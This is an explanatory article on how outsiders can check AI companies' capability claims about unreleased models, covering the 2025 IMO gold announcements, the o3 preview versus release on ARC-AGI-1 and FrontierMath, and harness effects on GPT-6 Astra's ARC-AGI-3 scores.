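# Capability Claims About Unreleased Experimental AI Models

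## What is claimed, and what outsiders can check

AI companies usually announce a new model at about the time they begin to sell it, so anyone who doubts the announcement can pay for access and test the model. Sometimes, though, a company reports a result from an unreleased model that only its own staff can run, and publishes just the answers. Several of the most striking claims about AI capability between December 2024 and autumn 2026 were of this kind. Most of them were about mathematics, where a reader can check a proof without knowing anything about its author.

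In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a system unavailable to the public had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world championship for high-school students. Both companies posted the proofs, and their graders found them correct. It is unclear how much outsiders can infer about a system from its correct proofs when they cannot examine the system itself.

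An announcement of this kind tends to merge four propositions:

- Correctness: the published answer is right.
- Conditions: the system produced the answer in the way the company described, within the stated time and with no more help than the company admits to.
- Generalization: the system would do as well on fresh problems of the same kind.
- Delivery: customers will get a system that good.

Any of these claims can be true without the next one being true. A correct proof may owe its key idea to an employee's hint. A system that needed no hints may have been tested on problems that were unusually easy for it, and a system that is strong in general may cost too much to sell.

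Outsiders can test such claims in two ways. In an output check, they verify the published answer or proof without using the system that produced it. In an independent run, someone other than the developer operates the system on problems of their own choice. Of the claims on the list, an output check can settle only correctness. Settling generalization requires an independent run. Settling delivery requires an independent run of the released version (the model or product that customers can run), so nobody can do it on the day of the announcement.

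The conditions of the original run are harder to check. If outsiders later run the same system under the same limits and it succeeds, that is good evidence that the original account was true, but it doesn't directly show what happened the first time. Checking that requires an independent observer at the original run or developer logs that outsiders have reason to trust.

### Whether the proof is right

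Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. Each problem is marked in whole points from zero to seven, so a perfect total is 42. Contestants must write proofs, not just final answers. According to the IMO, partial progress can earn partial credit, but full marks require a complete and correct argument. About half the contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so the score needed for gold depends on how difficult that year's problems are. In 2025, both companies claimed the minimum score for gold, which was 35 points, or five complete solutions.

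Grading at the IMO is called coordination. For each problem, the host country supplies a team of coordinators, who write a marking scheme before seeing any student papers. The team leaders and coordinators then mark the papers separately and meet to agree on a score. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to a problem captain, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to a jury of all the team leaders. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, a coordinator who blogs as vEnhance (2025) compares the leaders to defense attorneys and the coordinators to prosecutors, but says the meetings are friendlier than that. Most papers on the problem vEnhance marked in 2024 earned 0, 1 or 7. The scheme for vEnhance's 2025 problem was so harsh that the problem captain had to come over several times to assure a leader that it really was that strict.

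The details of marking matter for the AI results mainly when a system earns partial credit. As vEnhance understands the rules, the marking schemes are internal documents, so an outsider has little basis for judging whether a half-finished argument deserves one point or three. A claim of full marks is much easier to check, because any competent mathematician can read the proof and look for a gap.

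That also makes the dispute about who graded the proofs somewhat less important. Three former IMO medalists graded OpenAI's proofs, as Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reported, whereas Google DeepMind had IMO coordinators grade its own. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a grader at the 2025 Olympiad objected to companies' use of the phrase "officially graded", because consulting a few individual coordinators is very different from grading through channels that the whole official team endorses. The objection is fair, but it concerns the label, and readers could check the proofs themselves. In the discussion of *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one commenter went through both companies' answers to three of the problems and thought that all of them would most likely earn the full seven points, though one of OpenAI's went a long time without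 making progress.

Google's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), is unusually exact about what the IMO's grading covered. It ends with a note that the IMO confirmed the answers were complete and correct, but did not review the system, the processes or the underlying model.

A proof is harder to check by reading when it is long or in a field that few people know. The alternative is a Lean formalization, a proof written in the Lean language so that a computer can check every step. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, says in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that she has to spend hours on every line when a stranger sends her a proof in ordinary prose. With a formal proof, she says, the software checks the logic and she only has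 to understand the terms in the statement of the theorem.

That last job can go wrong. According to Lean's reference manual, checking a proof is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to what people informally mean by the theorem. The user must also trust that imported libraries weren't written with malicious intent. For example, the 2025 problem that vEnhance marked concerns functions $f$ from positive integers to positive integers such that $f(a)$ divides $b^a - f(b)^{f(a)}$ for all positive integers $a$ and $b$. It asks for the smallest constant $c$ such that $f(n) \leq cn$ for every such $f$ and every $n$. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If a translator carelessly declares every quantity a natural number, the difference becomes 0 whenever its second term is larger, and every positive integer divides 0. Functions such as $f(n) = n^2$ then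 satisfy the condition, although no constant $c$ can bound them, and Lean will still accept a valid proof about this altered problem.

A checklist from the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* covers the more mechanical ways a proof can fail. The code has to compile, and the file with the main theorem has to be among those compiled. The proof may use only Lean's standard axioms, since an author could otherwise assume the hard part. Finally, a person has to read the theorem's statement to judge whether the work proves what its author claims. People often have to translate the problem from ordinary language, too. Luong and Lockhart recall that experts had to put the 2024 Olympiad problems into formal languages such as Lean before Google DeepMind's earlier systems could attempt them.

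A Lean check, however strict, tests only the output. The same file would pass whether it was written by a machine, a mathematician or both together.

### How the system produced it

In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who wrote that the company's test followed the rules for human contestants: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in natural language from the official problem statements. These rules work well to prevent cheating by teenage contestants, but they leave out much of what matters when testing software.

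A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around the model, which may prompt it repeatedly, give it tools, coordinate several copies of it and check their answers. A model can do far better in one harness than in another, so a score measures the model and harness together. Instructions also matter. Google gave its system a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems to its instructions. Luong and Lockhart disclose both, and neither is improper, but a customer who types in only the problem is running a different test.

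Test-time compute is the computation a system spends on answering a question, as opposed to the computation spent on training it. Sheryl Hsu, one of Wei's colleagues, told Scientific American that late in the project the team increased the time the model could work on a problem to hours, and that the gains were surprising. The Olympiad's time limit does not cap test-time compute, because in the four and a half hours that a student works alone, a company can run as many copies of a model as it has chips for.

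One common way to use many copies is best-of-n selection: producing *n* answers and reporting only the one judged best. Riehl compares it to letting several students work separately and submitting only the strongest solution, and she suspects that human scores would also rise under that rule. If the system picks its own best answer, the selection is part of the system, and a customer could in principle buy the same thing at a higher price. But if an employee picks it, the result also depends on undisclosed help from a human mathematician.

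Selection can also happen after the fact, when a company tries many problems and announces the ones that worked. A published proof doesn't show how many attempts preceded it, so to correct for this selection, readers need the attempt count, which is the number of problems and runs the developer tried, including failures. Without it, nobody can calculate the single-run success rate, which is the share of all attempts that succeed, whether they are on different problems or repeated on one.

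The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in a statement quoted by The Sizzle, an Australian newsletter, that the organization could not validate the companies' methods, including the amount of compute used and any human involvement, or confirm that the results could be reproduced. The same newsletter quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medalist, warning against simple comparisons while the competing teams choose their own test methods. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, proposes that an arbiter from outside the AI companies set and publish the test parameters.

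Some of that has since happened. At the 2026 Olympiad, companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). So the companies no longer chose the timing, but the assurance that no human intervened comes from Xiaohongshu, one of the companies that reported a perfect score.

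### Whether it would work again

The Olympiad offers some protection against a system that has memorized the answers. The problems must not have appeared in any other competition, and everyone who knows them has to keep them secret until the contest is over. If a model's training ended before then, its training data cannot have included the official solutions, though it may have included something similar. Google's solution to the first problem was so neat, and so unlike the approach most people would take, that it made the commenter who expected all sevens slightly suspect that the training data, which outsiders cannot inspect, contained a functionally identical problem.

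The 2025 IMO was also a small test, with only six problems of uneven difficulty. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems both systems solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. vEnhance, who took part in the marking, also saw a large gap between the first five problems and the last. If they are right, a modest advance and a large one would both have earned 35 points, even on a perfectly honest test.

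An independent run avoids most of these difficulties because the outsider chooses the problems, decides how many to set and records the failures. But the outsider needs the same model in the same harness, with comparable test-time compute. A mathematician who tries the problems in a company's ordinary chat product is testing that product rather than the experimental model.

### What customers get

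The release gap is the difference in performance, and the delay, between an announced system and what the public can use. Companies sometimes acknowledge this gap. The Hans India's *OpenAI’s Experimental AI Matches Gold Medal Math Olympiad Performance, GPT-5 Launch Soon* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the company did not plan to release a model with gold-medal ability for many months. Hsu said that the methods behind the result were not in GPT-5, the product OpenAI was about to launch. Google's subscribers did get a model under the Deep Think name, which Breuer (2025), writing on the company's blog, called a "lightweight version". Readers often assume on their own that the announced system and the product are the same, which is an easy mistake when the two share a brand name.

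A developer may hold a model back for several reasons, and outsiders usually find it hard to know which one applies. The model may cost too much per answer. A system that works for hours on each problem, perhaps in many copies, may be affordable for six problems but not for millions of users. Its training may also be unfinished. Altman described OpenAI's model as experimental and said it incorporated new research techniques, and a model built to try out a technique can be excellent at proofs but a poor assistant. The developer may also want time to test for abilities that could be misused and to build safeguards.

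Commercial secrecy also limits what outsiders can check. Competitors can learn a lot from a model they can query freely, and more from a description of how it works. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at the Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that technology companies often keep key details private, in a field used to publishing nearly everything. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

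## o3: the December 2024 preview and the April 2025 release

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing, often at length, before answering). Willison, who live-blogged the announcement, noted that OpenAI was opening it only to researchers who wanted to help with safety testing. A model called o3 went on sale on April 16, 2025.

OpenAI supported its claims about the preview with results on two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 (a set of visual puzzles) and FrontierMath (a set of very hard mathematics problems). When outsiders tested the released version, it scored much lower on both than the preview had in December. The ARC-AGI-1 comparison is more informative because the same outside organization tested both versions.

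### ARC-AGI-1 before and after release

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The same unstated rule, such as "fill every enclosed shape with yellow," turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Most people find this easy, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2024, scored only 5%. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, publishes many of the puzzles but keeps a "semi-private" set of 100 to check whether a model has merely adapted to the published ones.

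ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that the preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private set in a cheaper configuration and 87.5% in an expensive one. The test was close to independent, except that OpenAI chose the two configurations. Even in the expensive configuration, the preview failed to solve about 9% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, although people find those puzzles straightforward. ARC Prize released the failed attempts for others to study.

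The preview attempted each puzzle six times in the cheaper configuration and 1,024 times in the expensive one. ARC Prize also published the total number of tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. Dividing those totals by the number of attempts gives an average of about 56,000 per attempt in both configurations, so the extra 12 points came from making more attempts, not from thinking longer in each one. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, published six months after the preview, reports that OpenAI had told the testers to set a separate parameter for the number of samples. It describes this kind of method as running several lines of reasoning in parallel and settling on an answer by vote or consensus.

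The cost of these runs is uncertain because OpenAI never set a price for the preview. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded the first published figure for the cheaper configuration, $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. ARC Prize later recalculated its estimates using the prices of products that OpenAI sold. By mid-2025 it listed the cheaper configuration at $200 per semi-private puzzle. In December 2025 it switched to the prices of o3-pro, a more expensive version of the released model, which changed the estimates to $26 per puzzle for the cheaper configuration and $4,560 for the expensive one. The choice of price mattered because ARC Prize's public leaderboard had a $10,000 spending limit, and at $200 a puzzle the 75.7% run would have cost twice that. For comparison, ARC Prize said it could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle.

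ARC Prize tested the released o3 within a week of its launch. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, where seven of the 100 puzzles got no answer and counted as wrong. At the high setting, the model answered only 37 puzzles, partly because ARC Prize's software waited for each answer in a single request and long requests kept timing out. It got 82% of those 37 right, but ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the puzzles it answered first tended to be easier.

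ARC Prize had a full result for the high setting by mid-2025. Its scores on the semi-private set, with its cost estimates where it gave them, were as follows:

| System | Setting | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview | 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview | 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Released o3 | low | 41% | – |
| Released o3 | medium | 53% | – |
| Released o3 | high | 60.8% | $0.50 |
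| o3-pro | high | 59.3% | $4.16 |

The first reports compared scores of 76% to 88% for the preview with 41% to 53% for the released model, which made the gap look somewhat larger than it was. At its best setting, the released o3 scored 15 points below the cheaper preview configuration and cost far less per puzzle.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model from the one it previewed in December 2024. The released model could take in images, while the preview handled only text. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other everyday uses. It had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles but said it had not trained the released model on them directly. Customers also could not get the level of test-time compute that the preview had used.

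ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training, so using them wasn't cheating, but the preview's score reflects some practice with the format. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training when it published the December results, so it could not say how much the practice had helped.

Compute probably explains part of the gap as well. At the same price per token, the preview's cheaper configuration cost about six times as much per puzzle as o3-pro. But o3-pro cost about eight times as much as the released o3 at its high setting and did no better, which suggests that the preview's advantage may owe much to its training. This evidence is weak because it covers only two products and 100 puzzles.

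### FrontierMath: over 25% or about 10%

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems written by mathematicians for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Each has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check, so nobody reads the reasoning as an Olympiad grader would. In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems. On April 18, 2025, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% for the released model (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

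OpenAI had announced two scores for o3, one above 25% and one of 10% or less, but without enough detail for outsiders to tell why they differed. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's tests, but its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more test-time compute, a more powerful harness or a different set of problems. OpenAI's statements to ARC Prize add a fourth possibility, that the models were different.

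More compute could explain much of the gap. Epoch AI limits how many tokens a model may use on each problem. It raised the limit tenfold to one million in November 2025 because models kept reaching it, which implies a limit of about 100,000 when it tested o3. On ARC-AGI-1, the preview had used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle even in its cheaper configuration. With more tokens, a model can finish long calculations that it would otherwise have to abandon, and it can try a problem more than once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a later OpenAI model, solved six of the 48 hardest problems in each of two runs, and eight across both runs. A system benefits from extra tries, however, only if it can recognize which of its answers is right.

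Differences in the harness could explain the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's FrontierMath scores for o3. In Epoch AI's harness, a model could reason, run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time and submit an answer. OpenAI may have given o3 better tools, or had it produce many answers and choose among them. Scores for o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in January 2025, suggest that such differences matter a lot. OpenAI reported 32%, while Epoch AI measured 11%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses this discrepancy. Since o3-mini was already on sale, there is no need to assume that OpenAI had tested a stronger version, so a threefold gap can arise without one. The o3-mini scores can't separate the effect of the harness from that of compute.

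The choice of problems can explain only part of the gap. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. A score of 25% on the smaller set is 45 problems. If the larger set contains all of the smaller one, and the system would have failed all 110 added problems, it would still have solved 45 of 290, or about 16%. Even then, something else has to account for the drop from 16% to 10%.

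The last explanation, a different model, is hard to test because it could account for a gap of any size. No outsider ran the preview on FrontierMath, so nobody can measure how much the change of model contributed.

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar. Epoch AI's *o3* now lists a score of 33% for the released model, apparently on the corrected version of the main problem set. OpenAI's 25% came from the uncorrected problems, so the new score doesn't confirm it, but it does show that the 10% figure depended heavily on the test that Epoch AI was using in April 2025. All of these scores are a poor guide to AI today, since Anthropic's publicly available Claude Fable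 5 was scoring 87% on the same main set by June 2026.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Some people also doubted the 25% because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI described the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing. For those, OpenAI would get only the problem statements.

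Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. When it then disclosed the partnership, it didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the arrangement. Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open with them, and said the contract had never stopped it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor. It also said it was free to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.

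According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the benchmark's problems. Outsiders can't check whether a company keeps such a promise. The Decoder also reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out problems.

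Some evidence counts against the suspicion that o3 had simply memorized the answers. Repeating a memorized answer takes little computation, so a model that had memorized them should do well even under tight limits, yet OpenAI's own lower score for o3 was 10% or less. The GPT-5 Pro runs on the 48 hardest problems also provide some evidence against memorization. OpenAI had access to 28 of those problems and their solutions, but five of the eight that GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 that Epoch AI held back. These numbers are small and concern a later model, so they don't rule out memorization by o3. Access can also help in subtler ways. For example, a developer who knows what the problems look like can adjust its harness to suit them.

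### Was the December claim false?

OpenAI's claim about ARC-AGI-1 was true. ARC Prize itself tested the preview on puzzles it had kept private, and the lower scores in April came from a different model with less compute. Nobody could buy the preview, and OpenAI invited confusion by selling a different model under the same name. ARC Prize now calls the December system "o3-preview" to distinguish it from the April model.

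The FrontierMath claim is probably also true of some system that OpenAI ran, but no outsider has confirmed it. Epoch AI's 10% score doesn't refute it, because Epoch AI tested a different model under tighter limits. The o3-mini scores make the claim more believable, because they show that OpenAI's way of running a model could produce much higher scores than Epoch AI's. Still, anyone who expected the released model to solve a quarter of FrontierMath in an ordinary test would have been disappointed.

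An accuracy score alone could not tell buyers what they would get. After testing reasoning models, ARC Prize concluded, "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science." It wants every score published with its cost, because developers can raise accuracy by spending more on computation. Publishing the cost would have helped with o3, but cost doesn't capture everything about a harness.

### GPT-6 Astra: one model in two harnesses

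A more recent test shows how much the harness can affect the same model's score. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the grid puzzles that consists of small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by making moves. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many moves that takes compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

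The harnesses differ in what a model can carry over from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries over only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

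The harness mattered more than Astra's reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. A model that retains information about how a game works doesn't have to use tokens working it out again.

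OpenAI had already complained about this problem in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published that July. It described how ARC Prize's harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, and also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with a test on which its models had done badly, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its complaint.

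ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Both are useful to know, so ARC Prize now reports both scores, and the higher one isn't necessarily the right one. Scores from different harnesses aren't comparable, however. The Next Web found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

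Unlike the o3 preview, Astra was about to reach customers when ARC Prize published its scores. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* says that a limited set of organizations would get the model that day, and that paying ChatGPT subscribers and developers would get it over the coming days. Developers can also turn on the memory features Astra used to score 99.9%, whereas OpenAI never offered customers the combination of model and compute that produced the preview's 87.5%.

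## OpenAI's experimental model at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

On July 19, 2025, seven months after the o3 preview, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced on X that an unnamed experimental model had reached gold-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. ARC Prize had tested the o3 preview, but OpenAI did all the testing of this model itself.

According to Wei's announcement, as quoted by Willison, the model worked under the contestants' rules: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in natural language. It solved the first five problems and offered no solution to the sixth. The three former medalists who graded the proofs agreed on the marks, which totaled 35 out of 42. According to Scientific American, 26 of the 630 human contestants scored higher.

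OpenAI posted the five proofs on GitHub. Almost everything else publicly known about the run comes from the team's social-media posts and interviews, the longest of which is *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. OpenAI released neither the model nor a paper explaining the method. It also didn't say how many attempts the system made in parallel, how it chose among them or how much computation it used. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a commentary that collects many of the posts, put the chance that the run cost more than $1 million at 80%, but that was a guess.

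### The five proofs

There is good evidence that the model's five answers are correct. Wei told Sequoia Capital that the team had hired outside graders, but readers don't have to rely on their verdict. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis are skeptical about much of the announcement but accept all five answers as correct. Epoch AI also examined the proofs and found no logical gaps.

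Readers had more complaints about the writing. The second problem is a traditional geometry problem, and Google's system gave a traditional geometric proof, while OpenAI's model converted the problem to algebra and worked through more than 300 lines. On the first problem, a person can reduce the general case to a small one with a single observation about a triangle of points. Both companies' systems used paragraphs of algebra to reach the same reduction, which Epoch AI attributes to a lack of spatial intuition. OpenAI's proofs were also written in a style that Wei called "a little atrocious," with clipped prose and many comments that the work was on track.

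Noam Brown, another member of the team, said on the podcast that they had considered asking ChatGPT to make the proofs more readable but posted the originals for transparency. That was the right decision, because a second model might have repaired a gap or introduced one, and readers would no longer have been checking what the first model wrote.

Epoch AI thought the real accomplishment was reliability, because the model solved five problems completely and could submit only one answer to each. But the model may have written several drafts before submitting an answer. If so, the credit for that reliability depends on whether the system or a person chose among them.

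### The conditions of the run

The team says it waited until the contestants had finished and the problems were public, then gave the problems to the model at around one in the morning. Brown went to bed, while Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the core team, kept the systems stable. Wei followed the model's partial progress and checked the proofs by hand before the graders saw them. Nothing in this account suggests that anyone helped the model, but everyone known to have watched the run worked for OpenAI, so outsiders have to rely on the team's word.

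The team's statements about the software are harder to reconcile. Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that the result involved "no evaluation harness." Brown later told Sequoia Capital that the team had scaled up parallel compute and that this had "a multi-agent component," meaning that several copies of a model worked on a problem. He said the team probably couldn't go into much detail about the techniques. Both statements can be true if Tworek meant only that nobody had built special software for the Olympiad. But software that coordinates several copies of a model is still a harness, and anyone who took Tworek to mean that one copy had written one answer was probably wrong.

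In July 2025, Terence Tao posted a widely read objection that concerned details of this kind. He argued against treating AI capability as a single quantity, because what a tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it gets and with how people report the results. As an illustration, he imagined an Olympiad team of six students whose leader changes the format of the exam. The students still write every solution, but a team that might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of the altered ones. The table compares his changes with what OpenAI's staff said about their run.

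| Tao's change to the exam | What OpenAI's staff said |
|---|---|
| Students get days per problem, or a machine that speeds up their time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours, with an undisclosed amount of parallel compute |
| The leader rewrites the problems in a convenient form | The model read the official statements |
| Students may use software, textbooks or the internet | No tools or internet |
| All six students work on a problem together | "A multi-agent component," with no details |
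| The leader gives hints and steers students away from dead ends | The rules were the same as for human contestants |
| The leader submits only the best of six solutions | No selection rule disclosed |
| The leader withdraws the team silently if it fails | Not addressed |

The team's statements, if trusted, rule out rewritten problems, outside tools and hints. They confirm some form of joint work but do not specify how much computation was used or how answers were selected. They also do not address whether any attempts were withdrawn without disclosure, so the number of attempts is unknown.

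This is why Tao warned against simple comparisons while the competing teams choose their own test methods. He also said he would not comment on self-reported competition results unless the developer had disclosed its method in advance. In a later edit, he said his remarks weren't about any single result. *IMO 2025* adds that the exam's content and difficulty change so much from year to year that even a common method wouldn't allow a fair comparison between this year's models and last year's.

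OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered Tao directly, but Brown explained why the company had not taken part in a test organized by the IMO. He wrote that about two months before the contest, the IMO had invited OpenAI to a formal version in which systems would write their proofs in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and according to Brown, nobody approached it about a natural-language version like the one Google's system took.

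The best reply to Tao is *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, which accepts his objections but says they matter mainly for ranking systems of roughly similar ability. It argues that nearly all high-school students would still score zero with most of these advantages, and that running many copies of a model in parallel is fair in a test if a company can also do it for useful work.

This reply counters the suspicion that the result was empty, because picking the best of many drafts helps only if at least one is a correct proof, and most systems available at the time rarely produced one. It is less convincing as a defense of the whole claim. A system that writes a correct proof in half its drafts is much easier to use than one that does so once in a thousand, particularly if an expert has to find the correct draft. OpenAI published nothing that would let outsiders tell how often its model's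 drafts were correct.

### How general the model was

OpenAI's staff were proudest of how general the approach was. Tworek said they had done "very little IMO-specific work" and had just kept training general models. Brown contrasted the model with earlier systems for games such as Go and poker, which researchers spent years developing to master one narrow task. Wei credited more test-time compute and advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones.

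Reinforcement learning is easiest when a program can check the answer, as it can for a competition problem whose answer is a whole number. A proof several pages long is harder to use because someone has to judge the argument, which can take experts hours. The team said it had found a way to improve models on such hard-to-verify tasks but didn't explain it. If the claim is true, it matters well beyond mathematics, since most of the work people want from AI can't be checked against a known answer.

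Even with access to the model, outsiders would need OpenAI's training records to check directly whether the team did "very little IMO-specific work." That claim is also compatible with a great deal of work on mathematics in general. Brown wrote that the team had spent months collecting, curating and training on high-quality math data, and Wei belonged to an OpenAI group called MathGen. A general training method can still produce a model that is much better at mathematics than at anything else.

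Marcus and Davis took the odd prose as a warning sign. Because earlier language models wrote smoothly even when their proofs were wrong, Marcus and Davis inferred that OpenAI's system wasn't simply a standard language model and might be useful in fewer fields. Epoch AI noticed the same style but suspected that it didn't mean much, because the logic was ordinary. Wei said that a small team in a hurry hadn't spent much effort on readability. His explanation seems at least as likely as Marcus and Davis's, since OpenAI clearly knew how to make a model write readable English.

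A general model should also do well on other tasks, which outsiders can test. Wei said the model did even better in internal tests on problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, than on Olympiad problems. Better evidence came in August 2025, when an OpenAI system entered the online AI track of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high-school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that it finished behind only five of the 330 human participants, under the same limits on time and submissions. The entry combined several models, and Brown said the best of them was the one that had won gold at the IMO.

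That supports the team's account, because OpenAI didn't choose the problems. But Brown's statement is the only evidence for how much the IMO model contributed. The contest also didn't test the hard-to-verify tasks that the team was most excited about, because a program is easy to check by running it. Both contests provide little evidence about research ability. Wei estimated that an Olympiad problem takes a talented person about 1.5 hours, while a research result takes 1,500.

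### The missing answer to problem 6

Only six contestants got full marks on the sixth problem. Hsu said that the team "threw a lot of compute" at it and that the model eventually returned "No answer." Wei considered this one of the more encouraging results because he had seen models' ability to recognize their own failures as an early sign that the research was working. Brown had heard from professors that when earlier models couldn't solve a problem, they produced convincing wrong answers that took a long time to check. A model that admits failure would save users much of that work.

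Outsiders, however, could see only that OpenAI had posted no sixth proof, which would also be true if the model had written a bad one and the team had held it back. Epoch AI called OpenAI's account plausible because language models are decent judges of whether a solution to this kind of problem is correct. A proper test would give the model many problems, including some it can't solve, and count its wrong answers and refusals. It would also have to count refusals on problems the model can usually solve, since a model that always declines to answer never makes a mistake.

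Brown described an informal test in which a Stanford mathematics professor sends him the same hard problem whenever OpenAI releases a reasoning model. The professor had told him that every earlier model's answer was wrong. Brown said the new model couldn't solve the problem either, but recognized that it couldn't. To OpenAI's credit, an outsider chose the problem, but Brown ran the model, and one problem is very little evidence.

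### GPT-5 and the experimental model at the ICPC

In September 2025 OpenAI entered the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which gives teams of university students five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, while the best human team solved 11. This time the company disclosed how much of the work a public model had done. It competed in an official AI track, and the contest's own judging system marked its submissions alongside those of the students, according to a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*. Outsiders therefore ran much more of this test than of the one in July.

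Candidate solutions came from GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August, and an experimental reasoning model that SiliconANGLE (2025) described as not yet publicly available. The experimental model also chose which solutions to submit. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, each on the system's first submission. The experimental model solved the last and hardest problem on the system's ninth submission.

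The experimental model was needed for only one of the 12 solutions, and the public model, GPT-5, wrote as many correct programs as the best human team. These results may understate the gap between the two models, because the experimental model also chose among the candidate programs. OpenAI's statement, as Willison quoted it, does not include the number of rejected candidates. If GPT-5 wrote several wrong programs for each correct one, a customer using it without that help might have solved fewer than 11 problems or needed more submissions. GPT-5 might also have recovered from some of its mistakes, since the rules allow another try after a failure, as the nine submissions on the last problem show.

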